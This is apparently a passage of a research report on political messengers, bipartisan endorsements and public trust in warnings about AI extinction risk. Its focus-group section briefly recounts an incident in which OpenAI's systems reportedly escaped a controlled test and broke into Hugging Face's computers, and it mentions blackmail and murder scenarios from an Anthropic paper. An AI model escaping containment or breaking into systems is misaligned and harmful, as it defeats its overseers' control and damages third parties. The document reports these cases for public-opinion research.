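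### Covid-19 policies in seven countries

Researchers have tested whether a rival's presence undermines a joint endorsement. In *Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies*, Flores, Cole and colleagues surveyed 12,955 people in Brazil, Israel, Italy, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States in August 2020. Each participant read either a pandemic plan that put public health first, with severe restrictions and an 18-month lockdown, or one that put economic recovery first, with fewer restrictions and a six-month lockdown.

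The researchers randomly attributed the plan to liberal politicians, conservative politicians, a coalition of both, or experts, including the World Health Organization. Participants rated their support from −3 to +3. The table gives the averages for people who identified with one side or the other.

| Who proposed the plan | Average support |
|---|---|
| Politicians from the rival side | 0.66 |
| A coalition of both sides | 0.93 |
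| Experts | 0.99 |
| Politicians from the participant's own side | 1.00 |

The coalition did almost as well as the participant's own side, and the difference could be due to chance. A government that shared the credit for its plan could therefore expect to gain support among its opponents and lose little or none among its own voters. The other side's involvement could have reduced support instead. Flores and colleagues cite a 2020 article by Nicholas Haas and Prabin Khadka, who found that endorsements by the other side's leaders reduced public support for peace settlements in civil wars.

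A plan from a coalition scored 0.27 points higher than one from the rival side, a modest gain equal to 4.5 per cent of the length of the scale. The content of the plan mattered more, since people rated the public health plan 1.26 on average and the economic plan 0.49. The effect of party was largest in Sweden and Italy and close to zero in the United Kingdom, while the United States was not exceptional.

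Flores and colleagues did not show anyone a plan without a proposer, so a coalition may have raised support or only avoided the loss that a rival's name would have caused. The researchers also asked participants how they felt about politicians and experts before showing them the plan. They acknowledge that these questions could have brought political rivalry to mind and exaggerated the effect of party, but American studies without such questions have found effects of similar size.

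In a second experiment, 2,463 of the American participants rated plans for distributing Covid-19 vaccines abroad between 30 October and 15 November 2020, just before or after the presidential election. Democrats rated a plan 1.13 on average when Joe Biden and other Democrats proposed it and −0.15 when Donald Trump and other Republicans did. Republicans rated a Republican plan 1.36 and a Democratic one −0.05. Across all participants, plans from a coalition or from experts averaged 0.96, compared with 0.49 for plans from a single party.

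The proposer's party mattered far more here than in the first experiment, changing support by over a fifth of the scale. The election may be one reason. A joint endorsement could help more in these conditions because a one-sided proposal lost so much of the other party's support.

Experts did about as well as coalitions in both experiments, and finding an expert is usually easier than persuading two rival politicians to appear together. Participants also felt more warmly towards experts than towards their own side's politicians. An expert who has endorsed a candidate may not get the same reception, which is why Flores and colleagues stress that experts need to remain nonpartisan.

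### Preventing a split and closing one

A joint warning might prevent the parties from dividing over a danger, yet fail to reunite them once they have divided. Suppose half of each party's voters worry about engineered viruses. A Democratic senator's warning raises the share to 60 per cent among Democrats and lowers it to 45 per cent among Republicans, a gap of 15 points. A joint warning that raised both shares to 58 per cent would have prevented that gap.

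Suppose the parties have already fought over the subject for years, and 80 per cent of Democrats and 30 per cent of Republicans worry about the danger. A joint warning that raises both figures by 8 points still leaves a gap of 50 points. To close it, the warning would have to move Republicans much more than Democrats, but many Republicans have spent those years hearing reasons to doubt the danger. They may also doubt that the parties really agree, because they remember what their leaders said before.

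The Covid experiments are mainly evidence about preventing partisan disagreement, because liberals and conservatives had no large, settled disagreement for a coalition to overcome. Flores and colleagues chose the pandemic partly because the virus was new and people had no long-standing party positions on it, though American politicians had been arguing about lockdowns for months by August 2020. Across the seven countries, liberals supported the plans more than conservatives did when liberal politicians proposed them (1.05 to 0.66), and conservatives supported the same plans more than liberals did when conservative politicians proposed them (0.93 to 0.66).

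Climate change is a harder test. Merkley and Stecula's message that both parties accepted the science neither significantly widened the partisan gap nor narrowed it. Among strong Republicans, this was still a better result than that of a Democratic message alone, which made them more sceptical.

### Reversing the parties on a carbon tax

In November 2016, Washington State voted on Initiative 732, a carbon tax that would have returned the money mainly through a lower sales tax. In *Partisan Barriers to Bipartisanship*, Ehret, Van Boven and Sherman (2018) used the initiative to test the effect of party endorsements on 504 of the state's voters. Some read that Democrats endorsed the policy and Republicans opposed it, and others read the reverse.

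Democrats supported the initiative more than Republicans did. The gap was larger when Democrats endorsed it than when Republicans did, and Ehret and colleagues found the same pattern in a replication with 1,178 people. But each version of the experiment set one party against the other, so it did not test what would happen if both parties endorsed the initiative.

Ehret and colleagues found that people who believed in climate change responded to the parties' positions as much as others did, and that people who knew more about the policy were more polarised. The second finding seems to contradict Bullock's and Tappin and McKay's finding that information weakens party cues, but those studies gave people information, whereas Ehret and colleagues measured what people already knew. Voters who know a lot about a policy have often learned about it by following politics closely, and people who do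 that tend to be stronger partisans.

The initiative lost by nearly 20 points. According to The Intercept (2018), climate activists campaigned against it, so some of the opposition came from people who already accepted the danger. Anderson, Marinescu and Shor (2019), in *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?*, studied this vote and a second failed carbon tax initiative in the state in 2018. They estimate that the campaigns reduced support by 20 percentage points, and attribute the opposition in an average precinct to dislike of higher energy prices. Differences in ideology accounted for 90 per cent of the variation between precincts. A joint endorsement might have softened that division, but voters would still have faced higher energy prices.

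In a 2014 national experiment, Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018, *Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy*) asked 1,056 people about either a carbon tax with offsetting tax cuts or a cap on emissions with tradable permits. Democrats in Congress had supposedly proposed the policy and Republicans opposed it, or the reverse. On a scale from −3 to +3, Democrats' support averaged 1.45 when their own party proposed the policy and 0.85 when Republicans did. Republicans' support averaged 0.67 when their own party proposed it and −0.07 when Democrats did.

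The gap between the parties was therefore 1.52 points when Democrats proposed the policy and only 0.18 when Republicans did. But much of the narrowing came from lower support among Democrats. In an audience with equal numbers from each party, average support would have been nearly the same, at 0.69 for the Democratic proposal and 0.76 for the Republican one.

If each party had supported a joint proposal as strongly as it supported proposals from its own politicians, as nearly happened with the coalitions in the Covid experiment, average support would have been 1.06. The gap between the parties would have been 0.78 points, much wider than with a Republican proposal. This is a guess, because Van Boven and colleagues did not test a joint proposal either. But it suggests that campaigners who need votes from both parties should not judge a messenger only by how much the gap narrows.

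The proposer's party also affected people's willingness to act. Among Democrats, 43 per cent agreed to email their representative in support of a Democratic policy and 30 per cent in support of a Republican one. Among Republicans, 30 per cent agreed to do so for a Republican policy and 22 per cent for a Democratic one. If the parties had equal numbers of voters, a Democratic policy would bring in about twice as many supportive emails from Democrats as from Republicans, while a Republican policy would bring in about the same number from each.

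### How much opposition people expect

Van Boven and colleagues found that people generally overestimate how strongly voters object to the other party's ideas. They asked the participants in the 2014 experiment to guess how the average Democrat and the average Republican would rate the policy. President Barack Obama said in 2016 that if he proposed something word for word from the Republican platform, 80 to 90 per cent of Republican voters would immediately oppose it. He may have been right about proposals with his own name on them.

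| Voters | Party proposing the policy | Estimated support | Actual support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Democrats | 1.55 | 1.45 |
| Democrats | Republicans | −0.05 | 0.85 |
| Republicans | Republicans | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Republicans | Democrats | −0.82 | −0.07 |

Participants predicted almost correctly how much voters would support their own party's policy, but were off by at least 0.75 points for a policy from the rival party. They expected Republicans to oppose Democratic proposals, when Republicans were neutral on average, and expected Democrats to be neutral towards Republican proposals, which Democrats actually supported.

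These mistakes can discourage people from saying what they think. Van Boven and colleagues interviewed four former members of Congress, including Bob Inglis, who described a talk he gave to House Republicans in Utah. He could see his listeners were interested, but nobody asked a question, because each expected some "loudmouth" to attack anyone who admitted to believing in climate change. In private, people told him something had to be done. Mickey Edwards, a former Republican congressman from Oklahoma, thought people would speak more freely if they knew others in both parties agreed with them.

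A joint message could help by showing listeners that members of both parties accept the claim. In the experiment, people who expected more support from their own party were more supportive themselves, and the researchers' statistical model attributes much of the effect of party to such expectations. The model can't rule out that people simply assumed others shared their opinion. In *The connections—and misconnections—between the public and politicians over climate policy*, Sherman and Van Boven cite later research in which people also greatly underestimated how many others cared about climate change and supported policies to address it.

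A 2016 survey by Van Boven and colleagues found that people also underestimated Republicans' belief in climate change. The average guess was 0.15, against an actual figure of 0.67, and even Republicans guessed only 0.41. By the survey's measure, 63 per cent of Republicans believed in climate change, while Pew found that year that only 20 per cent thought warming was mostly due to human activity. Van Boven and colleagues gave participants a definition of climate change and then averaged their agreement with four statements, so someone could count as a believer while doubting that humans were the main cause. Some people may have guessed too low because they had a stricter question in mind.

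### Pelosi and Gingrich share a sofa

In April 2008, the Alliance for Climate Protection, an organization founded by Al Gore, began airing a television advert with Nancy Pelosi and Newt Gingrich. Pelosi was the Democratic Speaker of the House, and Gingrich had been its Republican Speaker in the 1990s. Sitting on a sofa in front of the Capitol, they admitted that they didn't always agree, but both said the country must act on climate change. Another advert in the campaign paired Al Sharpton, a liberal civil rights activist, with Pat Robertson, a conservative television evangelist.

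Few Republicans could have made the point better than Gingrich, who had led his party to its first House majority in 40 years. Democrats also had reason to be surprised. Under Gingrich, the House had stopped funding the office that advised Congress on technology. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman whom Van Boven and colleagues interviewed, blamed Gingrich's speakership for the Republican Party's turn against science.

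The two politicians agreed on very little beyond the need to act. The advert urged viewers to demand action from their leaders but named no policy. A year later, House Democrats drafted their bill to cap emissions. Gingrich testified against it in April 2009, on the same day that Gore testified in favour. Gingrich did not formally break his word, because he had never promised in the advert to support a cap.

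He retreated further when he ran for the Republican presidential nomination. In November 2011 he called the advert probably the dumbest thing he had done in recent years, and a group supporting Mitt Romney used it in adverts against him. That winter he also said he had dropped a chapter by the climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe from a planned book.

The advert attracted much attention and put a leading Republican on television agreeing that the country should act. There is no good evidence of how it affected public opinion, because the Alliance broadcast it across the country and researchers had no comparable group who could not have seen it. Concern about the climate fell over the next two years, but the recession and the fight over the House bill could have caused that, so the fall does not show whether the advert helped a little, did nothing or did harm.

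Gingrich's apology may have mattered as much as the advert. Republicans who heard it learned that a former leader of their party regretted appearing with a Democrat on this subject. Other politicians saw how a rival could use such an appearance against them in a primary.

### Four former officials against nuclear weapons

In January 2007 two Republicans and two Democrats published a call in *The Wall Street Journal* for a world free of nuclear weapons. George Shultz had been Ronald Reagan's secretary of state, and Henry Kissinger had held the same post under Richard Nixon and Gerald Ford. William Perry had been Bill Clinton's secretary of defence, and Sam Nunn had chaired the Senate's Armed Services Committee. The four warned that nuclear weapons were spreading and that relying on them for deterrence was becoming more dangerous and less effective. Their proposals included deep cuts in arsenals,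 more warning time before a launch, and ratification of the treaty banning nuclear tests.

None of them could easily be dismissed as a lifelong opponent of the bomb. Kissinger had made his name in the 1950s with a book on how the United States might fight a limited nuclear war, and Perry had been responsible for the country's arsenal. They also reminded Republicans that Reagan had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. Carl Sagan had asked for deep cuts two decades earlier, but no former Republican secretary of state had joined him.

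A year later the four published a second article and listed more than a dozen other former senior officials, from both parties, who broadly supported their effort. Barack Obama and John McCain both endorsed the goal of a world without nuclear weapons during the 2008 campaign, and Obama made it American policy in a speech in Prague in April 2009. Opponents also came from both parties. Harold Brown and John Deutch, who had served as secretary of defence and director of the CIA under Democratic presidents, wrote in the same newspaper in November 2007 that the goal was unrealistic and even counterproductive.

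The four men made it easier for mainstream politicians to talk about abolition, and their article is a plausible reason both candidates did so. It is harder to credit them with a change in the arsenals. In December 2010 the Senate voted 71 to 26 to approve New START, a treaty with Russia that limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Kissinger and Shultz had publicly supported the treaty, and 13 Republicans voted for it. But Obama had also promised tens of billions of dollars to modernise the nuclear weapons complex, which some Republicans had demanded, and the treaty replaced one that had expired.

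Earlier treaties had won more Republican votes without any such campaign. The Senate approved the first START treaty by 93 votes to 6 in 1992 and another agreement with Russia by 95 to 0 in 2003. It rejected the test ban treaty in 1999 and has not approved it since. New START might have failed without the four men's support, but there is no way to know.

Their example can't show how much the mixture of parties mattered either, because they were experts as well as politicians, and some were arguing against positions they were known for. A statement by four Republicans with the same experience might have had a similar effect in the Senate, where Obama already had the Democrats' votes.

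### Why joint warnings are scarce

The four people who wrote the nuclear article had all left office years before, so voters could not punish them for it. Gingrich held no seat in 2008 either, and he disowned the advert when he sought votes again. Serving politicians take a bigger risk. Van Boven and colleagues observe that politicians feel the same party loyalties as ordinary citizens but also have their jobs to protect. Skaggs told them that districts dominated by one party tend to nominate loyal partisans, who then choose the leaders and influence which bills leave committee.

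Party leaders may also refuse to join a message because they think a joint message would work. Mitch McConnell, who led the Senate Republicans under Obama, told *The Atlantic* in 2011 that they had worked hard to avoid being associated with the Democrats' proposals. He said that if people saw a measure as bipartisan, they would assume the parties had settled their differences. An opposition that wants to win the next election has little reason to give the government that advantage.

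Joint warnings are therefore scarcest when they would be most useful, after an issue has divided the parties. Sherman and Van Boven contrast the environmental laws that both parties supported in the 1970s with the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, the largest climate law in American history, which passed without a single Republican vote. This contrast also shows why joint statements can look more effective in the historical record than they were. Politicians mostly make them on subjects where their parties are already close, so the public may agree for the same reasons the politicians do, and the statements may have added little.

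When politicians from rival parties do appear together, they may avoid the most divisive part of the subject. In *A Megastudy of Behavioral Interventions*, Goldwert and Vlasceanu describe a large experiment on climate advocacy whose materials include a bipartisan message about the infrastructure law that President Biden signed in 2021. In one video, Biden talks about protecting Americans from extreme weather. In the other, the Republican senator Rob Portman talks about faster permits for construction. Viewers see both parties supporting the same law, but only Biden talks about a danger. Portman had announced that he would not seek re-election before he helped to negotiate the law.

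Politicians can also reduce the political risk by joining in pairs. The Climate Solutions Caucus, which Carlos Curbelo and the Democrat Ted Deutch founded in the House in 2016, admitted a Democrat only together with a Republican. This kept the group balanced and meant that new Republicans did not join alone. But members did not have to support any particular policy, and in July 2018 most of the caucus's Republicans voted for a resolution condemning carbon taxes.

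Politicians risk the least by joining with the other party before either has taken a position, as senators from both have done with some proposals on AI. A Republican who joins a Democrat then isn't contradicting his colleagues and has no earlier statement to retract. But he also has less to gain, because few voters care about a danger they have barely heard of. The publicity that makes them care may come from a politician in only one party.

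## Whom the public believes about AI risk

The people who warn that AI could destroy humanity include professors, the heads of the companies that build it, employees who have resigned, politicians, clergy and YouTubers. Nobody seems to have asked the public to rate all of them on the same question. The available data are better evidence of how people see each kind of messenger than of whose warning they would accept.

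### Academic scientists

Scientists in general start with higher public trust. In a 2025 Edelman Trust Institute survey of 28 countries, 76 per cent of people trusted scientists, compared with 54 per cent for journalists and 49 per cent for government leaders, according to Nature's *The surprising truth about trust in science* (2026).

Americans think less of AI scientists than of climate scientists or scientists in general. For *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) surveyed representative samples of more than 1,500 adults each. They asked about climate scientists in November 2023, and about AI scientists and scientists in general in February 2024 and again a year later. The table gives average ratings from 1 to 5, where higher is more favourable. The last row shows the gap between liberals and conservatives on a scale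 that combines 13 such ratings.

| | AI scientists, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 | Scientists in general, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.83 | 3.91 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.62 | 3.56 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.31 | 3.19 |
| Unbiased in their field | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.24 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.99 | 2.85 |
| Gap between liberals and conservatives | 0.28 | 1.32 | 0.85 |

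AI scientists trail climate scientists by only 0.18 points on competence but by 0.65 on trustworthiness. People seem to think AI scientists know their subject almost as well, but doubt their values and caution.

These doubts may not hurt the credibility of a scientist who warns about AI. Many participants probably took "AI scientists" to mean the people who build chatbots. Someone who thinks AI research has harmful side effects already partly agrees with a professor who says so. Walter and colleagues did not ask about scientists who criticise the technology, so their figures can't show how the public would respond to them.

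Political outlook explained 31 per cent of the variation in people's views of climate scientists, but only 2 per cent of the variation in their views of AI scientists in 2025. Liberals thought better of all three groups than conservatives did, though the gap in views of AI scientists had narrowed from 0.48 points the year before.

A poll for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, asked 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 whom they trusted most for guidance on AI safety. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that AI researchers at universities came first, and that international bodies, researchers at non-profit organizations and independent technology journalists also did well. One person in five trusted nobody. The share was 29 per cent among conservatives, 31 per cent among Republican women and 30 per cent among people who were very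 concerned about AI's long-term impact.

*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), a University of Wisconsin survey of 2,519 adults from October 2025, found that Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to consider AI very or extremely risky for society (49 and 47 per cent). The parties did differ in how far they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, but Eom and colleagues do not give the size of this difference.

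The Wisconsin result fits the last row of the table, where liberals and conservatives disagree much more about scientists in general than about AI scientists. A professor who warns about AI could therefore be seen as partisan even though the subject isn't yet partisan. Her reception may depend on whether conservatives see her mainly as an AI expert or as another university scientist asking for regulation.

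### Company heads

The heads of AI companies can claim knowledge that no professor has, because they see their systems before outsiders do, but they struggle to win public trust. In a January 2026 poll for Tech Oversight (2026), a group that wants tighter control of large technology companies, 49 per cent of respondents had an unfavourable opinion of Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, and 34 per cent had a favourable one. Only 8 per cent had a very favourable opinion of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

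Many Americans also doubt that AI companies act responsibly. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September 2026, 73 per cent worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Gallup (2026) found that Americans had become less likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly.

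Republicans now think better of most AI companies than Democrats do. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of corporate reputations, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024. By May 2026 the gap had grown to 12 points (Axios, 2026). Anthropic, whose head Dario Amodei often warns about AI, ranked 15th out of 100. Companies with smaller partisan gaps generally had better reputations.

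Republicans are not necessarily more likely to believe Altman's warnings. Pauer and colleagues found that people who trust those managing a hazard tend to see less risk in it. A Republican who thinks well of OpenAI may expect it to keep its systems under control, while a Democrat who thinks badly of it may readily accept a warning about its products.

The most direct evidence comes from a poll of 2,064 American adults that the research firm Public First carried out for Politico in mid-September 2026. About half thought that AI executives believed their own warnings that the technology could destroy humanity. Another 26 per cent thought the warnings were a marketing strategy to make AI products seem more powerful or important, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*.

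In the same poll, 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. If only half thought the executives were sincere, at least one American in eight saw that risk but was unsure of their sincerity or doubted it.

### Why would anyone warn about his own product?

An executive who warns that AI could kill everyone seems to be speaking against his own interest, which usually makes a speaker more believable. In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* stresses that they signed voluntarily, and argues that they now seem baffled when the public believes them.

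There is good reason to think the warnings are sincere. Industries rarely discourage demand for their own products, and these warnings give customers a reason to stay away, juries a reason to find the company negligent, and legislators a reason to restrict it. In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow down, with support from Altman and Elon Musk, and 55 per cent of people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll thought slowing down would be a good thing.

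AI companies' warnings may also be good advertising. A product that might overpower humanity must be extremely capable, which appeals to investors and ambitious engineers. Customers don't expect current chatbots to kill them, so the warning may not lose the company many sales. The company also gives up little else by issuing it, as long as it keeps building. An executive can even cite the danger as a reason for a responsible developer like himself to build the technology first.

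Other critics think the warnings are a bid for favourable regulation. A large company can afford safety tests and lawyers that would ruin a small one, and a company known for caution may find new rules easier to meet. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on American elections, accuse the campaigners they call "doomers" of promoting regulation that will favour Anthropic. These super PACs are backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of Donald Trump. Anthropic received early investment from two of the AI safety movement's largest donors.

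Anthropic has replied that good governance requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself. The accusation comes partly from Anthropic's competitors, who have a commercial reason to make it. Still, an executive who asks the whole industry to slow down risks less than one who slows down alone, because rivals would have to slow down too. If the executive's company is ahead, a general slowdown might even protect its lead.

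A man may honestly fear a technology and also notice that his fear impresses investors. But the mere suspicion of advertising greatly weakens a warning. The invented messenger who had a lot to lose would warn with probability 0.4 if a danger were real and 0.05 if it were not, so his warning raised a listener's belief from 10 to 47 per cent. If she thought there was an even chance that he was advertising, and that he would then warn with probability 0.8 whether or not the danger was real, the two probabilities would become 0.6 and 0.425. The likelihood ratio would fall from 8 to 1.4, and her belief would rise only to 14 per cent.

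AI executives can be sincere and still mislead people. They work with colleagues who have staked their careers on AI transforming the world, so they may overestimate both its promise and its danger. The Politico poll covered executives' honesty, but people who believe they are honest still have to decide whether their judgment is sound.

Companies may persuade people more by accepting a visible loss than by issuing another warning. Anthropic refused to let the American military use its technology for purposes that included mass surveillance of Americans, and the government blacklisted it. In May, Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) asked people to react in their own words. Respondents across party lines praised the refusal, and some took the blacklisting as proof that Anthropic was right. The praise may partly reflect the question, which mentioned the surveillance of Americans, something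 few people would defend. People can also admire the refusal without believing that AI could cause extinction. Still, Lupia and McCubbins would expect this reaction to a costly effort.

### Staff who stay and staff who leave

Employees of AI companies share some of their bosses' inside knowledge and have less to gain from a higher share price. Those who resign also give up a salary, and sometimes much more. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the demand and let former employees keep their shares.

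Even resigning from an AI company doesn't remove all suspicion of a person's motives. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives in a race towards self-improving superintelligence. He insisted that his statement was not a marketing ploy, but some commentators were unconvinced, according to the Polish site Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją*. Coxon had written that people who build AI sincerely believe it could destroy humanity within the decade, which a cynic could read as advertising how powerful Anthropic's products are.

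Some of Coxon's former colleagues give similar warnings but have not left. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Listeners may reasonably wonder why he still works there. He could answer that he does more good by making the technology safer from the inside, but outsiders can't check this as easily as they can check that Coxon left.

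The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Kokotajlo denies that safety advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies, but sees a real risk that many are too close to the companies and too reluctant to propose solutions that would hurt them. Former staff who still have friends or investments in the industry are open to this suspicion.

No pollster appears to have asked how much the public trusts former employees on AI. The Future of Life Institute's poll asked about company executives and engineers as a single group, which may hide a large difference in how much people trust each. People who knew little about AI's current abilities trusted that group as much as university researchers, while better-informed people trusted the researchers more.

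### Politicians and clergy

Politicians have little technical knowledge of AI, and voters do not think highly of their record on it. In an AP-NORC poll from autumn 2026, 67 per cent of Americans disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, and few thought either party had an advantage on the issue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). These are judgments of policy, and a voter who dislikes a senator's AI policy could still believe his warning.

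Some politicians make up for their lack of expertise by appearing with experts. Senator Bernie Sanders made a widely watched video about superhuman AI with Jeffrey Ladish, a former security engineer at Anthropic. He also headlined a forum in Washington with Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, where researchers and people from the industry also spoke. People who dislike Sanders may trust the experts less for appearing with him, as Republicans may have come to doubt climate science because of Gore.

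Clergy have no technical expertise, but listeners may credit them with moral judgment and see no commercial motive. Pope Leo XIV told cardinals two days after his election in May 2025 that AI posed new challenges for human dignity, justice and labour, and he linked AI to his choice of name. Nobody seems to have published a figure for how much Americans trust clergy on AI. The reaction of conservative Catholics to Pope Francis's climate letter suggests that a religious leader can't count on the support of believers whose party disagrees with him.

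### Online creators

Groups that campaign against dangerous AI have begun to pay YouTube and TikTok creators, who have built up years of familiarity with their audiences. The videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British organization, drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One video it paid another creator to make drew 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored of the popular science programme SciShow drew 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 such projects.

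In that institute's poll, social media, traditional news and science communicators were Americans' main sources of information about AI. But people may watch a video without believing it, so the view counts do not measure how many changed their minds. Few of these creators are experts, so their credibility depends on the research they describe and on their reputation for describing it fairly.

Payment gives viewers a reason to doubt a creator's motives, just as campaign contributions gave people a reason to doubt Rick Perry's motives for his order on the HPV vaccine. A creator's need for an audience also gives viewers a reason for doubt. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, told other creators that one of his videos had failed until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder". It then got 10 million views. The title had some basis, since "murder" referred to a detail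 in an Anthropic research paper, but a viewer who learned this story might take his next title less seriously.

Hank Green, the writer and YouTuber behind SciShow, said in a statement that he leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us, and that he wants his audience to hear a variety of views. His openness may make him more credible to sceptical viewers, because they can see that he isn't simply repeating his sponsor's opinion, but it also means they hear the warning from someone who doesn't fully believe it.

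### The Engagious focus groups

The research firm Engagious tested warnings about AI on conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. Participants turned a dial to show their moment-to-moment reactions as they listened to a script. The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that this argument was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives.

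For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three names with an account of how OpenAI's systems had escaped from a controlled test and broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious describes the effect as sizeable, and found that people no longer dismissed future dangers as scaremongering.

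This is weak evidence that conservatives distrust the three executives. Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time, adding an acknowledgement that the danger sounded like science fiction and replacing a claim that AI makes people stupider with one that it is dehumanising. The groups also met in different weeks, while AI was constantly in the news, and participants were not randomly assigned to scripts. Engagious does not state how many people took part, but focus groups are usually small, and a few talkative members can sway the rest.

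Party loyalty doesn't explain the July result well either. Musk had spent more than a quarter of a billion dollars supporting Trump and other Republicans in the 2024 elections, so conservatives had a partisan reason to listen to him. But they heard his name together with two others, so there is no way to tell which of the three put them off, if any did. They may have wanted better evidence than the opinions of three rich men.

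Listeners who heard about the attack on Hugging Face still had to trust a messenger, because they had to believe that the attack had happened. But OpenAI had admitted it, and admitting a particular failure is more embarrassing than giving a general warning about the future. Hugging Face could also have contradicted a false account. An executive who estimates the chance of extinction admits no particular failure, and there is no victim who could contradict the estimate.

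The July participants supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The proposals included government testing of AI systems, mandatory reporting of dangerous incidents and a switch to turn systems off in a crisis. Conservatives liked these measures better than "more regulation" in general. Campaigners who mainly want such laws may not need to persuade people that AI could kill everyone.

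### A weak messenger or a weak message

A warning about extinction may fail to convince people because of who gives it or because of what it claims. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* tested the second possibility by comparing 18 short messages about AI. Three concerned existential risk, and the rest dealt with jobs, children, inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In October 2025, 1,063 American respondents each saw 15 sets of four messages. From each set, they picked the most and least compelling reasons to act, for example by signing a petition.

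*From Catastrophic to Concrete* describes existential risk as the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in its detailed results the theme came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, so some messages about catastrophe do appeal to conservatives.

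This method shows which messages people prefer but not whether any of them works, since one theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had moved people to act. Each theme was also tested with only three messages, a small sample of what could be said about it. One unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been neutral. The organizations behind the test favour campaigns about everyday harms. This is no reason to reject the result, but it would be useful for someone else to repeat the test.

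The test did not vary who gave the warning, so it can't show whether the messages on extinction would have worked if a trusted scientist had delivered them. It does offer another explanation for Engagious's result. The August script still warned of distant dangers but supported the warning with a concrete, recent event, and people may have responded to that event rather than to the absence of Musk, Altman and Amodei.

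### Experiments that come close

No published experiment seems to have randomly varied who delivers a warning about extinction from AI while keeping the words the same. Several have varied the text. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) randomly assigned some participants to read a "Doomsday" packet of articles about severe, large-scale risks and others to read more neutral material, but it was not designed to compare messengers.

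*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) varied the messenger and the message together. AI experts read a randomly chosen passage by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading textbook on AI, by the technologist Bill Joy, or by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. A fourth group read a *WIRED* article that did not mention existential risk. Russell summarised the fear that AI will not do what people want, Joy wrote mostly about other technologies, and Aschenbrenner described a vivid near-future scenario. Any difference between the passages' effects could therefore be due to the argument as easily as to the writer.

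*Paper Summary* describes a 2023 study of the American and Dutch public that has the same difficulty. Participants gave their views before and after seeing one of several media items, such as a video of Musk's "last warning", a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's fears or an article from Vox. A follow-up, Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News*, added more items and a measure of concern from 0 to 10. People who have just seen a warning may also guess what answer the researchers hope for when asked the same question again.

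People can respond differently to the same speakers depending on how much they already know about the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of 89 people who answered before and after a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20 per cent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. The newcomers may have relied on the speakers more because they knew less, or they may have been hearing the arguments for the first time.

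Brodeur and colleagues tested the same message from a scientist and a journalist, but the message was about AI's effect on the environment. Their experiment is therefore a poor guide to how people would respond to an executive or a senator who warned that everyone might die.

A proper test would be expensive but not difficult. Six groups could read the same warning, each attributed to a different kind of messenger, while a seventh read it without attribution and an eighth read nothing. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations in each party separately would take about 390 Democrats and 390 Republicans in every group, or 6,240 people altogether. Altman, Amodei, the academic computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu all signed the one-sentence statement of 2023, so a survey could truthfully attribute the same words to any of them.

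## Whether warnings about AI can stay free of party

When the Democrat Ted Lieu signed the 2023 statement on extinction from AI, neither party had a position on the danger. Three years later President Trump called the danger a hoax, and many Democrats won seats after campaigning against the technology industry. Voters are less divided than these events suggest, and some campaigners still hope that AI will not become as partisan as climate change.

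### Where voters stand

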